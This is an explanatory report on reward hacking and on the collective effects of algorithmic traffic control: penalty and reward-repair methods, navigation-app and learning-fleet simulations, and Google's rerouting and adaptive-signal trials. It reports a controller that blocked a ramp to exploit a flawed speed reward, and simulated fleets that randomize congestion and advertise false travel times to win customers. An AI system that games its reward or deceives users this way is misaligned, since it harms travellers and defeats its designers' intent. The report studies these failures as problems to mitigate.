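| Trained on speed, with the χ² penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on speed alone made the result 25 times worse than ordinary driving. With the χ² penalty, training on the same flawed reward achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement that the true reward would have given. The standard penalty, which depends only on the choice of action in each situation, did nearly as well in traffic but did not help in the pandemic and insulin tasks. A third type of penalty had a good median of −1.34 across its five runs but a standard deviation of 22.6, which is about what one run as bad as training on speed alone would produce.

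These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers found by checking the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a city with a flawed objective couldn't do this. Their method still requires guessing how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward. It assumes that the true reward could be any function with that correlation, and trains the controller to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method on the merge task and others. On the merge task, performance was also higher on average and steadier when the researchers varied the true reward.

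Liu and colleagues also found that controllers trained with the earlier method still got into some situations that the base policy never produced. This happened because the software that estimates how unusual a situation is had received too little training. Training it more thoroughly reduced the problem but increased the computing time for the traffic task from about 5 hours to 10.

A second version of the method restricts the possible rewards to weighted sums of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. It identifies which weights would hurt the controller most, so an engineer can see where the objective is vulnerable. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included a quantity missing from the proxy, such as commute time in the merge task, so it is better suited to misweighting than to these ontological errors.

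All these penalties limit unexpected improvements as well as unexpected harms. The more closely a controller has to follow present practice, the less it can improve on it, which is a problem when the base policy is poor.

### Repairing the reward from comparisons

The other option is to correct the objective itself. Designers usually do this by hand. They train a controller, watch it do something absurd, edit the reward and try again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that automates the editing. In each round on the merge task, the method trains a controller on the current reward, then records 19 runs of it and 19 of a reference controller that imitates human driving. A judge then picks the better run in each of the 361 possible pairs of one run from each controller.

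The method learns a correction from these answers and adds it to the original reward. If the original reward ranked a pair as the judge did, the correction for those runs stays near zero. If it ranked them the wrong way around, the method tends to lower the reward for the worse run rather than raise it for the better one. This assumes that the designer's reward is mostly right but too high for a few kinds of behavior, such as blocking a ramp. Raising the reward for the better run could also teach the controller to copy the reference, including its mistakes.

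On the merge task, the repaired reward produced a better controller than the reference. Controllers that the researchers later retrained from new random starting points also performed close to the best achievable level. After one round of comparisons, the method even repaired a reward that left out vehicle speed, the main measure of traffic flow. However, traffic was the only one of the four tasks where the method did not significantly outperform every alternative. Learning a reward from comparisons alone did about as well there, so starting from the designer's flawed reward saved little effort.

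Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered it too expensive to ask experts for so many comparisons, so they used a formula to generate the judge's answers from the true reward, with some random error. The experiment therefore shows that the repair works when the judge can reliably tell which run has better traffic overall. A driver held on the ramp and a driver passing on the highway might rank the same two runs in opposite orders, but a single formula leaves out that kind of disagreement.

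## Simulations of many optimizers sharing one network

When many optimizers share a network, travelers can end up worse off even if each optimizer has a sensible objective and meets it, because each one changes the conditions that the others respond to. The controller that stopped cars on a ramp, by contrast, did harm because its reward was wrong. In Braess's network, drivers who each choose their own fastest route already make everyone's trip slower. Navigation services, automated fleets and learned signal controllers can cause the same kind of harm faster and in larger groups. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, where researchers can change every vehicle's instructions at once and rerun the same hour of traffic.

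### Navigation services

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities*, simulated an hour of traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They based the trips on GPS records from thousands of private cars and took the routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, MapBox and three TomTom options (fastest, shortest and eco). For each service, they raised the share of vehicles following its advice from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The remaining vehicles took a slightly lengthened version of the simulator's fastest route, to imitate imperfect human choices. They ran each setting ten times, changing which vehicles used the service.

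The main measure was route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used. It rose by about 1 percent or less at low adoption, then fell once adoption passed a threshold of roughly 25 to 50 percent. A later version, *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues), adds figures for highways and major arteries, which make up about 6 percent of each network. The table gives results for heavy traffic.

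| | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of route diversity at full adoption | 12–14% | 4–7% | 10–14% |
| Adoption rate with the lowest emissions | 70–80% | 60–100% | 20–70% |
| Carbon dioxide saved at that rate | about 27% | 12–22% | about 3% |
| Main roads' share of emissions, from no adoption to full adoption | 18% to 36% | 10% to 26% | 26% to 34% |

The adoption rate that reduced emissions most depended on the service. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom options kept reducing emissions up to full adoption, while the savings from Bing and MapBox peaked at 60 or 70 percent adoption and then shrank. In Rome, as adoption rose, four services eventually raised emissions above the level with no navigation service, by 9.1 percent for Bing, 4.6 percent for MapBox, 2.2 percent for Google Maps and 0.5 percent for TomTom's fastest route. TomTom's eco option followed the same general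 pattern as the others. In light traffic, the services usually cut emissions, and the savings grew with adoption.

Cornacchia and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the services giving the same route to everyone making the same trip. A few vehicles following that advice spread traffic out by using roads that other drivers miss, but they crowd the recommended road if every vehicle follows it. Lower diversity is not necessarily harmful, since main roads are built for heavy traffic and side streets become quieter. (Some towns have had the opposite problem and closed streets to app traffic.) But people who live beside the main roads breathe more exhaust, and according to the emissions figures, crowding can cancel the benefit of faster routes.

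The simulation probably overstates this crowding. The researchers requested routes for a future date to keep real-world accidents and roadworks out of the results, so the services based their routes on typical traffic and had no data on the simulated jams. A service with live data would have sent some drivers elsewhere, although live data can also make too many drivers switch at once.

Google's own simulation was more favorable. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues modeled Salt Lake City from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on a day in December 2020, with 82,500 to 137,000 trips an hour. In the baseline, vehicles took routes that people had driven, according to location records. The researchers then randomly selected as many vehicles as had requested directions from Google Maps at that time of day and gave each one the fastest route at departure. They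 chose these routes using travel times from the simulation that were at most ten minutes old.

On average, the selected vehicles cut their travel time by 6.5 percent and their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 percent. Among those whose route changed, travel time fell by 12.5 percent and emissions by 3.4 percent. The model's trip times typically differed from observed ones by 17 percent off-peak and 25 percent at the peak, which is more than the savings. Some of that error should cancel when the two scenarios are compared, because both use the same model.

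The Salt Lake City results are compatible with those of the Italian simulations, which also showed savings in light traffic and at low adoption. In Salt Lake City, only some vehicles followed the service, pandemic traffic was light, and the routes took account of simulated congestion. Arora and colleagues expect larger savings as congestion returns. The Italian results are consistent with this when adoption is low, but not always when it is high.

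The two studies also measured different groups. The Italian emissions figures cover every vehicle, whereas the Salt Lake City savings cover only those that Google Maps routed. If a fifth of drivers saved 6.5 percent of their travel time and the rest each lost more than about 1.6 percent, total travel time would rise. The Salt Lake City paper gives no figure for the other drivers. Nothing in it suggests that they lost that much, and they may have saved time as app users left congested roads. A live rerouting experiment, which Google has also run, is a better way to measure the effect on them.

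### Eco-routing for a whole city

Navigation services can also choose routes that burn less fuel. In *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated what would happen if every commuter in six American cities took such routes at the peak hour. In their main comparison, drivers count a liter of fuel as equal to nine minutes of travel and change routes until none can lower their own combined total of time and fuel. The table compares this equilibrium with the ordinary one, in which drivers consider only time. The 2050 figures assume the fastest of the three population growth scenarios tested.

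| | Emissions saved, 2025 | Travel time added, 2025 | Emissions saved, 2050 | Travel time added, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 8.4% | 13.6% | 12.4% | 31.0% |
| Dallas | 3.0% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| Pittsburgh | 3.2% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Miami | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Denver | 2.5% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Philadelphia | 3.4% | 1.6% | 4.1% | 3.1% |

Eco-routing cut emissions in all six cities but also made trips take longer. San Francisco had the largest savings and the largest delays. By 2050 its average trip would take 46.4 minutes with eco-routing and 35.4 without. Eco-routing saves fuel mainly by shortening the distance driven, and as a city grows, the short routes become congested. Eco-routing also does little to offset the effect of population growth on emissions. San Francisco's population rises by 59 percent in this scenario, and its emissions rise by 82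 percent even if everyone uses eco-routing throughout.

This is still a user equilibrium, in which each driver minimizes their own weighted sum of time and fuel, so total emissions may not be as low as possible. The time-only equilibrium doesn't always minimize total travel time either. In Pittsburgh's fast-growth scenario, giving fuel a very small weight (a liter counted as 15 seconds) reduced both emissions and travel time.

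Full adoption reduced emissions in every American city, but in Rome four of the six services ended up raising them. This is probably because the simulated American drivers responded to the congestion they caused. The American model also uses a smooth formula for delay, in which a full street never blocks the junction behind it.

Shi and colleagues found that widening the most critical 0.46 percent of road links would reduce emissions by 3 percent and travel time by 28 percent. In their model, the number of car trips depends only on population, so the results leave out any extra trips that the faster roads would attract.

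### Fleets that learn their routes

Automated vehicles could learn routes from experience instead of following a formula. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in the small Hungarian town of Csömör, who each made the same trip every day and had three possible routes. After 1,000 days, when traffic had settled, they replaced 377 drivers with automated vehicles that each learned separately by reinforcement learning. The human drivers kept their habits for the next 3,000 days, then adapted alongside the automated vehicles for another 2,000.

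The researchers repeated the experiment with six objectives. The table shows the change in average travel time compared with the all-human traffic, so negative values mean faster trips.

| Objective | What each automated vehicle tries to do | Automated vehicles | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Minimize its own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative | Minimize its own time and the fleet's, equally weighted | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
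| Social | Minimize its own time and everyone's, equally weighted | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | Minimize its own time and maximize the human drivers' | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | Minimize everyone's average time | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | Maximize the human drivers' time | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four objectives gave almost identical results. The fleet gained, human drivers lost a little, and the overall result improved slightly. Part of the fleet's gain probably came from replacing people who, in this model, sometimes pick a slower route at random. The automated vehicles filled the best routes and pushed some human drivers onto worse ones. Giving everyone's travel time half the weight in the objective barely helped human drivers, whose loss shrank from 0.70 to 0.66 percent.

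The altruistic fleet had the objective that a city would want, yet it made overall traffic 7 percent slower. The vehicles' failure to learn must be the reason, rather than the objective itself, because the original traffic pattern was still available and would have scored better. In the terms that Schumacher and colleagues used for signal rewards, the vehicles' reward was expressive but not informative. Each vehicle's reward was the average travel time of everybody who set out within five minutes of it, about 200 vehicles on average. A route that saved the vehicle a full minute without affecting anyone else would improve its reward by only 0.3 seconds. Hundreds of other vehicles were trying out routes at the same time and could easily hide a difference that small.

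### Why separate learners face a moving target

A reinforcement learner estimates how good each choice is from past results. This works well if the same choice keeps producing similar results. But when other vehicles are learning too, last week's travel times reflect routes that many of them no longer take, so the estimate is out of date.

Suppose 100 vehicles choose between two identical roads, each of which takes 10 minutes plus 6 seconds for every vehicle on it. On the first day, 60 take road A and 40 take road B, so the trips take 16 and 14 minutes. Any one driver on road A would save time by switching. If 10 of them switch, both roads take 15 minutes and nobody has a reason to move again. But if 24 switch, road B becomes slower, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.6 on road A.

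Let m be the number of vehicles that switch for each minute of difference between the roads. Each day, the imbalance is then multiplied by

1 − m/5.

If m is 5, the roads balance after one day. If m is between 5 and 10, traffic overshoots, but by less each day. Above 10, the swings grow. When m is 12, the number of vehicles on road A goes from 60 to 36, 70, 23, 88 and then zero on successive days. All the vehicles then spend 20 minutes on one road while the other is empty, even though each responded correctly to accurate information about the day before.

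Making the vehicles learn more slowly prevents these swings, but training takes longer. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) tested how much longer in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, using a tiny network with 22 vehicles and two routes. Vehicles on the shorter route have to give way to those on the longer one where the routes meet. Traffic can settle with everyone on either the short route, which is best for all, or the long one.

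When the researchers replaced one human driver with a learning vehicle, every algorithm they tried quickly found the best route. When 10 vehicles learned at once, only two of the tested algorithms found it within 8,000 simulated days (about 22 years of daily trips). Some algorithms had trouble with as few as four learning vehicles, and as the number rose, the share that found the best route fell toward the level expected from random choice. Letting the human drivers adapt as well could shift traffic from the good equilibrium to the bad one.

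No city would accept years of trial and error on its streets, and Psarou and colleagues argue that simulators don't yet reproduce human route choice well enough to be used instead. Because their network is deliberately simple, their results show that common learning methods can fail on an easy problem, but not how often they would fail in a city. Two of the methods succeeded, and a company could use those or keep its vehicles from all learning at the same time.

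### Fleets paid by market share

Travel times can also swing because a fleet operator benefits from making them unpredictable. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, considered a company that routes connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs) and wants as many drivers as possible to hand over control. If drivers have similar attitudes toward automation, the company can often win them all over by sending cars the way their drivers would have gone. If attitudes vary, it may do better by crowding a randomly chosen road each day.

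Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, simulated this with 200 drivers and two identical roads. The travel time on a road with q vehicles is 5 × (1 + (q/100)²) minutes. Each driver has a factor that weights time spent in the fleet. Ten minutes in an automated car feel like seven minutes of driving to someone with a factor of 0.7, and like twelve to a reluctant driver with a factor of 1.2.

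An example with these settings shows why randomness attracts customers. If the fleet divides the cars evenly, both roads take 10 minutes, and the reluctant driver would rather drive alone. The fleet could instead pick a road at random each morning and put 80 cars on it and 120 on the other. It would always send the reluctant driver down the quiet road and the willing driver down the busy one.

| | Even split | Random uneven split |
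|---|---|---|
| Travel time on the two roads | 10 and 10 min | 8.2 and 12.2 min |
| Average time for someone driving alone | 10 min | 10.2 min |
| How the trip feels to a reluctant fleet customer (factor 1.2) | 12 min | 9.8 min |
| How the trip feels to a willing fleet customer (factor 0.7) | 7 min | 8.5 min |
| Average travel time for all 200 | 10 min | 10.6 min |

With the uneven split, both customers prefer the fleet to driving themselves, because they would otherwise have to guess which road will be quiet. The company gains a customer while the average trip gets longer. People who drive themselves would also have to leave earlier to be sure of arriving on time.

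In the full simulation, a single fleet that randomized its routing won a larger share of drivers than one that divided traffic evenly, and travel times became longer on average and much more variable. Results with two competing fleets were mixed, but a fleet that kept dividing traffic evenly could not compete with a rival that randomized. The randomizing fleets also did better in the long run when they advertised half the achievable travel time, even though the simulated drivers trusted a fleet less after each broken promise.

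Jamróz and colleagues suggest that cities pay operators partly for market share and partly for low average travel time across all traffic. When travel time had about half the weight, routing cars evenly became competitive again and randomizing no longer gave operators an advantage. The simulation used exact data on every driver's attitude, which a real company could only estimate, and its two identical roads made it unusually easy to hide which was quicker. A city therefore could not simply copy the 50 percent weight.

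### Training signals and routes together

Signals and navigation services affect each other, so another approach is to train both with overlapping objectives. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Optimization of Traffic Signal Control and Vehicle Routing*, did this on a simulated network of 17 signals based on the street plan of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Each signal had a controller that was rewarded for reducing waiting time. Another 12 controllers, placed where routes divide, were rewarded for completed trips. Every controller also received a fraction of the rewards of other controllers whose traffic it affected, with smaller fractions for more distant ones. It was also given information about what those controllers were doing.

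| | Signals and routes | Signals only | Routes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles arriving in an hour | 3,646 | 3,412 | 3,157 |
| Average delay | 60.3 s | 67.7 s | 86.6 s |
| Average queue per approach (vehicles) | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

Controlling both signals and routing cut average delay by 11 percent compared with controlling signals alone. The routing controllers did poorly with fixed signals and did not improve during training. Peng and colleagues did not test a version in which both types of controller learned without sharing rewards, so the gain may come from having more to control rather than from the shared objective.

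The joint system performed well as long as more than 70 percent of vehicles followed its directions. The paper contrasts this with an earlier routing method that worked best at 30 percent compliance. That method used only local information and sent too many vehicles on long detours at higher compliance. The Italian navigation services had a similar weakness, since they gave each driver a route without accounting for how many others would get the same one.

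In these tests, vehicles that ignored the directions stayed on preset routes. Real drivers could switch to a road that the system had just cleared, the response that causes trouble in Smith's examples. The system may therefore be less stable in a city than in the simulation.

Larger networks make learning harder. Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation*, report that reinforcement-learning methods that were competitive on small networks got much worse at city scale, and sometimes lost to a simple shortest-path calculation. Their alternative uses large language models, with one choosing the districts that each vehicle passes through and others choosing the streets within each district. The training reward is

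α × (individual reward) + (1 − α) × (shared reward),

where the shared part improves as average travel times fall in the districts along the route. This system beat nine other methods on four real road networks, the largest with 1.6 million roads.

Each part of a blended reward must still be specified correctly. The paper defines the main term of the individual reward as actual travel time divided by the sum of actual and free-flow travel time. This term rises as a trip gets slower, so a controller trained on the printed formula would get more reward from it by delaying people. The formula is probably an error in the write-up.

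### Car chargers that follow the same price

Home controllers can also interfere with each other. Suppose 100 households each have an electric car that needs two hours on a 7-kilowatt charger every night. If owners get home at an even rate between 5 and 9 p.m. and their cars start charging right away, at most 50 cars charge at once and draw 350 kilowatts. With another 200 kilowatts for cooking, heating and lights, the neighborhood's peak is 550 kilowatts.

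The electricity company now offers a low price from midnight to 7 a.m., and every household installs a controller that charges the car as soon as the price drops. The evening peak falls to 200 kilowatts, but at midnight all 100 chargers switch on and draw 700 kilowatts. Other night-time use adds 50 kilowatts, so the new peak is 750 kilowatts, 36 percent higher than the old one.

Every controller has minimized its household's bill. Spreading the charging evenly over the seven cheap hours would cost each household the same and keep the night-time load at 250 kilowatts, but the controllers' objectives don't favor that schedule. Moving the lowest price to 3 a.m. would only move the peak, because all the controllers would shift their charging to match. Starting each charger at a random time between midnight and 5 a.m. would reduce the load to about 330 kilowatts, without any communication between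 homes or change to anyone's bill.

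## Field trials of adaptive signals and coordinated routing

Google Research tested coordinated routing on real streets by changing Google Maps' recommended routes for six months in ten American cities. Three were on the West Coast (Seattle, San Francisco and Los Angeles) and three in the Northeast (New York, Boston and Philadelphia), and the other four were Chicago, Salt Lake City, Atlanta and Miami. The earlier Salt Lake City simulation compared ordinary app routing with the routes people had already been driving. The live experiment compared two kinds of app routing, one designed to find each driver's quickest trip and one designed to also keep traffic off crowded roads. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the experiment for Google in *The power of collaboration*. The full paper, *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*, appeared in *Nature Cities*.

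### How Google rerouted drivers

In each city, the researchers chose about 100 road segments with a history of bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic. A navigation app gives each segment a weight, based mainly on expected travel time, and picks the route with the lowest total. Google raised the weights of the chosen segments, so the app could recommend a route that avoided them even if it was slightly slower. The software favored alternatives with similar travel times and road types. The recommendation changed for under 2 percent of the trips Google observed.

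Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes over a chosen segment and 31 minutes around it. If the app adds a 2-minute penalty to the segment, it compares 32 minutes with 31 and recommends the detour, which takes the driver a minute longer. By the app's estimates, no driver on such a trip can lose more than 2 minutes, so whoever sets the penalty also sets the maximum delay. In theory, the penalty should equal the delay that the driver would cause everyone else on the road. Google's method therefore resembles a toll, except that it changes the app's recommendation instead of charging drivers.

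*Googlova navigacija vas nalašč pelje po počasnejši poti*, an article in the Slovenian computer magazine *Monitor*, describes this as a change of objective from each driver's travel time to the average for all vehicles. More exactly, the software still optimized each trip separately, but the researchers adjusted the quantity it minimized in the hope that average travel time would fall.

### What happened to traffic

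| Roads measured | Change in driving speed |
|---|---|
| Chosen segments, all ten cities | about +2% |
| Chosen segments in Los Angeles | about +4.6% |
| Chosen segments in Atlanta | +3.3% |
| All affected segments | about +0.35% |
| All affected segments, busiest morning and afternoon hours | about +0.5% |

The separate figures for Los Angeles and Atlanta come from Interia's *Mapy Google celowo kierowały na objazdy. Zaskakujący test w miastach*, a Polish news report. The affected segments include both roads that gained traffic and roads that lost it, so the 0.35 percent is the closest of these figures to a network-wide result. Arora and Kreidieh describe it as less certain than the result for the chosen segments, but still positive. They conclude that people who don't use a navigation app gained too, since everyone on a road benefits when it speeds up.

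In San Francisco, Google rerouted some drivers from the crowded US 101 freeway to Interstate 280. According to Interia, drivers who stayed on US 101 saved tens of seconds, and the rerouted drivers noticed almost no difference.

The press also reports that trips became 0.7 percent shorter, but Interia applies the figure to the average trip, while Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, applies it to cars in the congested areas. Roepel's version fits the other results better. Someone who spends a third of a trip on the chosen segments would save about 0.7 percent if those segments became 2 percent faster, whereas the average gain on all affected roads was half that size. On a 30-minute trip, 0.7 percent is about 13 seconds.

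Average speed can also rise while some roads get slower. If the chosen segments carried a quarter of the driving on affected roads, a 2 percent gain there would add 0.5 percentage points to the average gain. An average gain of 0.35 percent would then mean that the other roads had slowed by about 0.2 percent. Detours can also make trips longer. If 2 percent of trips became 10 percent longer, total distance would rise by 0.2 percent, which would cancel more than half of the gain in speed. Total travel time for all trips would account for both effects, and it is the measure needed to test for Braess's paradox.

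Arora and Kreidieh estimate that fuel consumption per mile or minute fell by 0.5 to 1 percent on the chosen segments. They project that permanent use could cut a city's carbon dioxide emissions by thousands of tons a year, but the experiment did not test permanent use.

These gains are small compared with the theoretical maximum. If the price of anarchy in a city is between 1.11 and 1.22, as the Singapore study estimated, perfect coordination would cut total travel time by 10 to 18 percent. Google changed fewer than one recommendation in fifty, and only where a similar route was available, so one would expect a small effect. Changing ten times as many might not help ten times as much, because the good alternatives would fill up.

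### Who chose, and who knew

Google's researchers chose the cities and road segments, and so determined which drivers would get a different route. Arora and Kreidieh mention no role for city governments and no notice to drivers. The journalist Smith (2026) emphasizes the lack of consent in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, published on a partisan American news site. Monitor objects that Google alone decided whom to sacrifice.

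"Sacrifice" is a strong word for a delay that most people wouldn't notice. Roepel points out that users could still pick another route, but drivers have little reason to look for one if they believe the app is already showing them the quickest. Google also decided how small the delay would be. With a larger penalty on the same segments, the same software would send people on longer detours.

The rule about similar types of road addresses an older complaint. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) reported a finding by Alexandre Bayen's team at Berkeley that drivers following mapping apps spent many more minutes on side streets. Bayen later collaborated on Google's experiment. In Atlanta, the experiment moved traffic from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, and each received a smaller increase. People living beside those roads still got more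 traffic, even if the roads could handle it.

### Adaptive signals in Pittsburgh and Beijing

Reports on adaptive signals usually give much larger improvements. An older, often-quoted example is Surtrac, a Pittsburgh system that uses sensors and AI to retime signals as traffic arrives. *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* (Mirjalili, 2026) repeats the results of Surtrac's pilot from a 2019 Carnegie Mellon University news story. Travel time fell by 25 percent, waiting by 40 percent and estimated emissions by more than 20 percent.

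Percentages like these depend heavily on the old timings. Suppose drivers wait 10 minutes in total on a route with signal plans that are years out of date, 7 minutes after engineers update the plans, and 6 minutes with adaptive control. The adaptive system can then advertise a 40 percent cut in waiting, although updating the old plans would have achieved three-quarters of it. Compared with the updated plans, adaptive control saves 14 percent. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a city deciding whether to buy the system needs the smaller number. (The larger one is still relevant if the city would never get around to updating its plans.)

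AI has controlled the signals at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district since June 2026, according to the commentary *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (新京报 [*Beijing News*], 2026). The system uses radar and other sensors to adjust the lights to current traffic. It also checks conditions every 15 to 20 minutes, which traffic police used to do by hand. A round trip along Chaoyang Road passes 58 signals. Outside peak hours, a driver used to stop 18 or 19 times on that trip and now stops 7 or 8 times, about 60 percent less often.

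Neighboring Haidian district has installed a similar system at 19 junctions. According to *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026), a report in the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, the system can propose about 200 timing changes within 50 seconds and lengthen a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is crowded. At 13 of the junctions, vehicle speeds rose by about 21 percent and a congestion index fell by about 19 percent.

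The two Haidian figures may measure nearly the same thing. A 21 percent rise in speed shortens a trip over the same distance by about 17 percent. Many congestion indexes divide actual travel time by travel time on an empty road, so an index of that kind would fall by the same percentage. The report compares the new system with signals that kept the same timings 24 hours a day, which are easy to improve on. A comparison with SCOOT or SCATS, which have adapted to traffic for decades, would be a much harder test of what the AI adds.

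Both Beijing reports give results for the old and new signals, but neither includes a comparison group or a margin of error. If the test drives were typical, a 60 percent drop in stops is too large to be ordinary variation, so Chaoyang Road probably did become smoother for people driving along it. The *People's Daily* article *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明（唠“科”）* (October 2026) still described AI signal control in the city as a pilot.

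### Side streets, pedestrians and buses

None of these signal results shows what happened to people who were crossing the main road instead of driving along it.

| Trial | What the reported figures cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Google's rerouting | Speed and estimated fuel use on chosen and affected roads | Pedestrians and bus passengers |
| Surtrac pilot | Overall travel time, waiting and estimated emissions | Separate results for side streets, pedestrians and buses |
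| Chaoyang Road | Off-peak stops for drivers who travel the whole road | Peak hours, side streets, pedestrians, buses and adjoining districts |
| Haidian | Vehicle speed and congestion at 13 junctions | Pedestrians, buses and the surrounding streets |

The figures also leave out any traffic that the faster roads attract later.

Chaoyang Road shows why side streets matter. Eleven fewer stops over 58 signals, at perhaps 30 seconds a stop, would save a driver on the main road about 5.7 seconds per signal. Suppose the system achieved this by lengthening the side streets' red from 60 to 75 seconds in a 120-second cycle. The average wait there, again calculated as the red time squared over twice the cycle, would rise from 15 seconds to 23.4. Total vehicle delay would still fall if each side street carried less than about two-thirds of the main road's traffic. But people on the side streets would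 wait an average of 8.4 seconds longer, as would pedestrians who cross the main road during the side street's green.

The system may have reduced stops without making side-street drivers worse off. Better offsets help main-road drivers get several greens in a row without changing the green splits. The *People's Daily* also says that drivers no longer wait at a red when nobody is coming the other way, which would help people on side streets most. Off-peak traffic leaves plenty of unused green time to reassign, but rush hour leaves much less, and the published count of stops doesn't include rush hour.

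Pedestrians can wait longer even if the green splits stay the same, because adaptive systems often lengthen the cycle in heavy traffic to raise capacity. If pedestrians arrive at random and can start crossing during 10 seconds of a 90-second cycle, they wait 80²/180, or about 36 seconds, on average. With the same 10 seconds in a 120-second cycle, they wait 110²/240, or about 50 seconds. Vehicle detectors in the road measure the benefit of the longer cycle but not the extra 15 seconds that pedestrians wait.

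A trial has to measure these groups separately to find such losses, as the London bus-priority trials did for buses.

A planned Australian trial will have equipment that can count more people. The City of Moreton Bay, north of Brisbane, intends to test AI control at one junction in the suburb of Petrie in late 2026. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, will track cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians. The supplier is the Austrian company Swarco. *Светофор сам решит, кому ехать* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a pseudonymous report on a Russian technology site that cites ABC News, puts the cost at 170,000 Australian dollars.

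A signal controller that can detect pedestrians still needs a rule for how much their time counts. Mirjalili imagines a junction beside a school at 8:30 a.m., with a line of cars, a full bus, a cyclist and children who want to cross. The controller has to make some of them wait, so Mirjalili argues that a city should decide its public goals before it chooses the technology. According to Darth Sahara, the published details of the Petrie trial included no target for waiting time and no safety criteria as of August 2026. Without a target set in advance, the council could call the trial a success based on whichever measure improved.

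The council also can't learn much about a network from one junction. It would have to measure delay at the neighboring junctions to find out whether the queues had moved there.

### Which trials can detect harm across a network

A before-and-after study compares traffic under the old system with traffic under the new one. If the study runs long enough, the measured difference can include the effects of everything people do in response, but it also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as the weather, school holidays, roadworks and fuel prices.

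Before-and-after comparisons can be misleading, as a study of computer networks shows. Data packets compete for capacity there somewhat as cars do on roads. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) tested experimental designs on data from a period when nothing had been changed, so any effect they found would be false. Before-and-after comparisons would have found effects in most of the measures, while designs that alternated between treatment and control days would have found none. The error rate for roads could be quite different, because the main experiment lasted only five days and road traffic is subject to different disruptions, such as school holidays.

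Medical trials solve this problem by assigning people to a treatment at random. That doesn't work well on a shared road, because rerouting one driver changes the trip for the others. In the San Francisco case, if Google had randomly sent half the drivers on US 101 to Interstate 280 and compared the two groups, the rerouted drivers would have looked worse off by tens of seconds. In fact, the rerouted drivers lost almost nothing, and the others gained because the rerouted drivers had left. Cornacchia and colleagues also chose vehicles at random, but they used a simulation, which let them compare totals for the whole city.

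Google avoided the problem by switching whole cities between modified and ordinary routing on alternate days, which researchers call a switchback design. On modified days, the new routing applied to every trip in the city that would have crossed a chosen segment. Each day's results include both the drivers who gain and the drivers who lose, and changes in season or fuel prices affect both kinds of day about equally. This let Google detect a change as small as 0.35 percent, which ordinary fluctuations would hide in a before-and-after study.

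A trial that switches signal timings daily can miss the extra traffic that new timings attract, because people adjust slowly. Suppose new timings immediately cut a 30-minute trip by 2 minutes, but if the city kept them, extra traffic would add 3 minutes over the following months. The trip would then take 31 minutes. If the city instead alternates between old and new timings every day, people can't tell which kind of day it is, so they respond to the average, and about half the extra traffic appears on both kinds of day. Trips then take 29.5 minutes with the new timings and 31.5 with the old ones. The new timings appear to save 2 minutes, although keeping them would make the trip a minute longer than it was originally.

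The same gap affects Google's result. Drivers who don't use the app, or who ignore its advice, may notice after a few weeks that US 101 is faster and move back to it. In the Knight-Pigou-Downs example, such switching erased the entire gain from improving a road. Six months was long enough for drivers to change their habits, but much of that change would also have appeared on the ordinary-routing days, so comparing the two kinds of day could not isolate it. The experiment is good evidence that coordinated routing helps on the day it is used, but only weak evidence of its effect if a city left it on for years.

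Longer periods allow more time for adjustment. Cities can do this fairly easily with signals, since operators can store the old plans and switch the adaptive system off for several weeks. Minnesota did the equivalent with its freeway ramp meters in 2000. Longer periods also make the results less precise, because six months contains about 90 pairs of alternate days but only three pairs of four-week periods, and a wet month or major roadworks could dominate one of those pairs.

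A trial could avoid switching back by randomly choosing which cities or separate districts get the new system and leaving it on for a year. Detecting an effect of half a percent this way would take many cities, because cities differ from each other by far more than that.

| Trial design | Harm that appears the same day | Harm that builds up over months |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Only if it is larger than other changes | Only if it is larger than other changes |
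| Random drivers on the same roads | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Whole city switches daily | Yes, even if fairly small | No |
| Whole city switches every few weeks | Yes, if moderately large | Partly |
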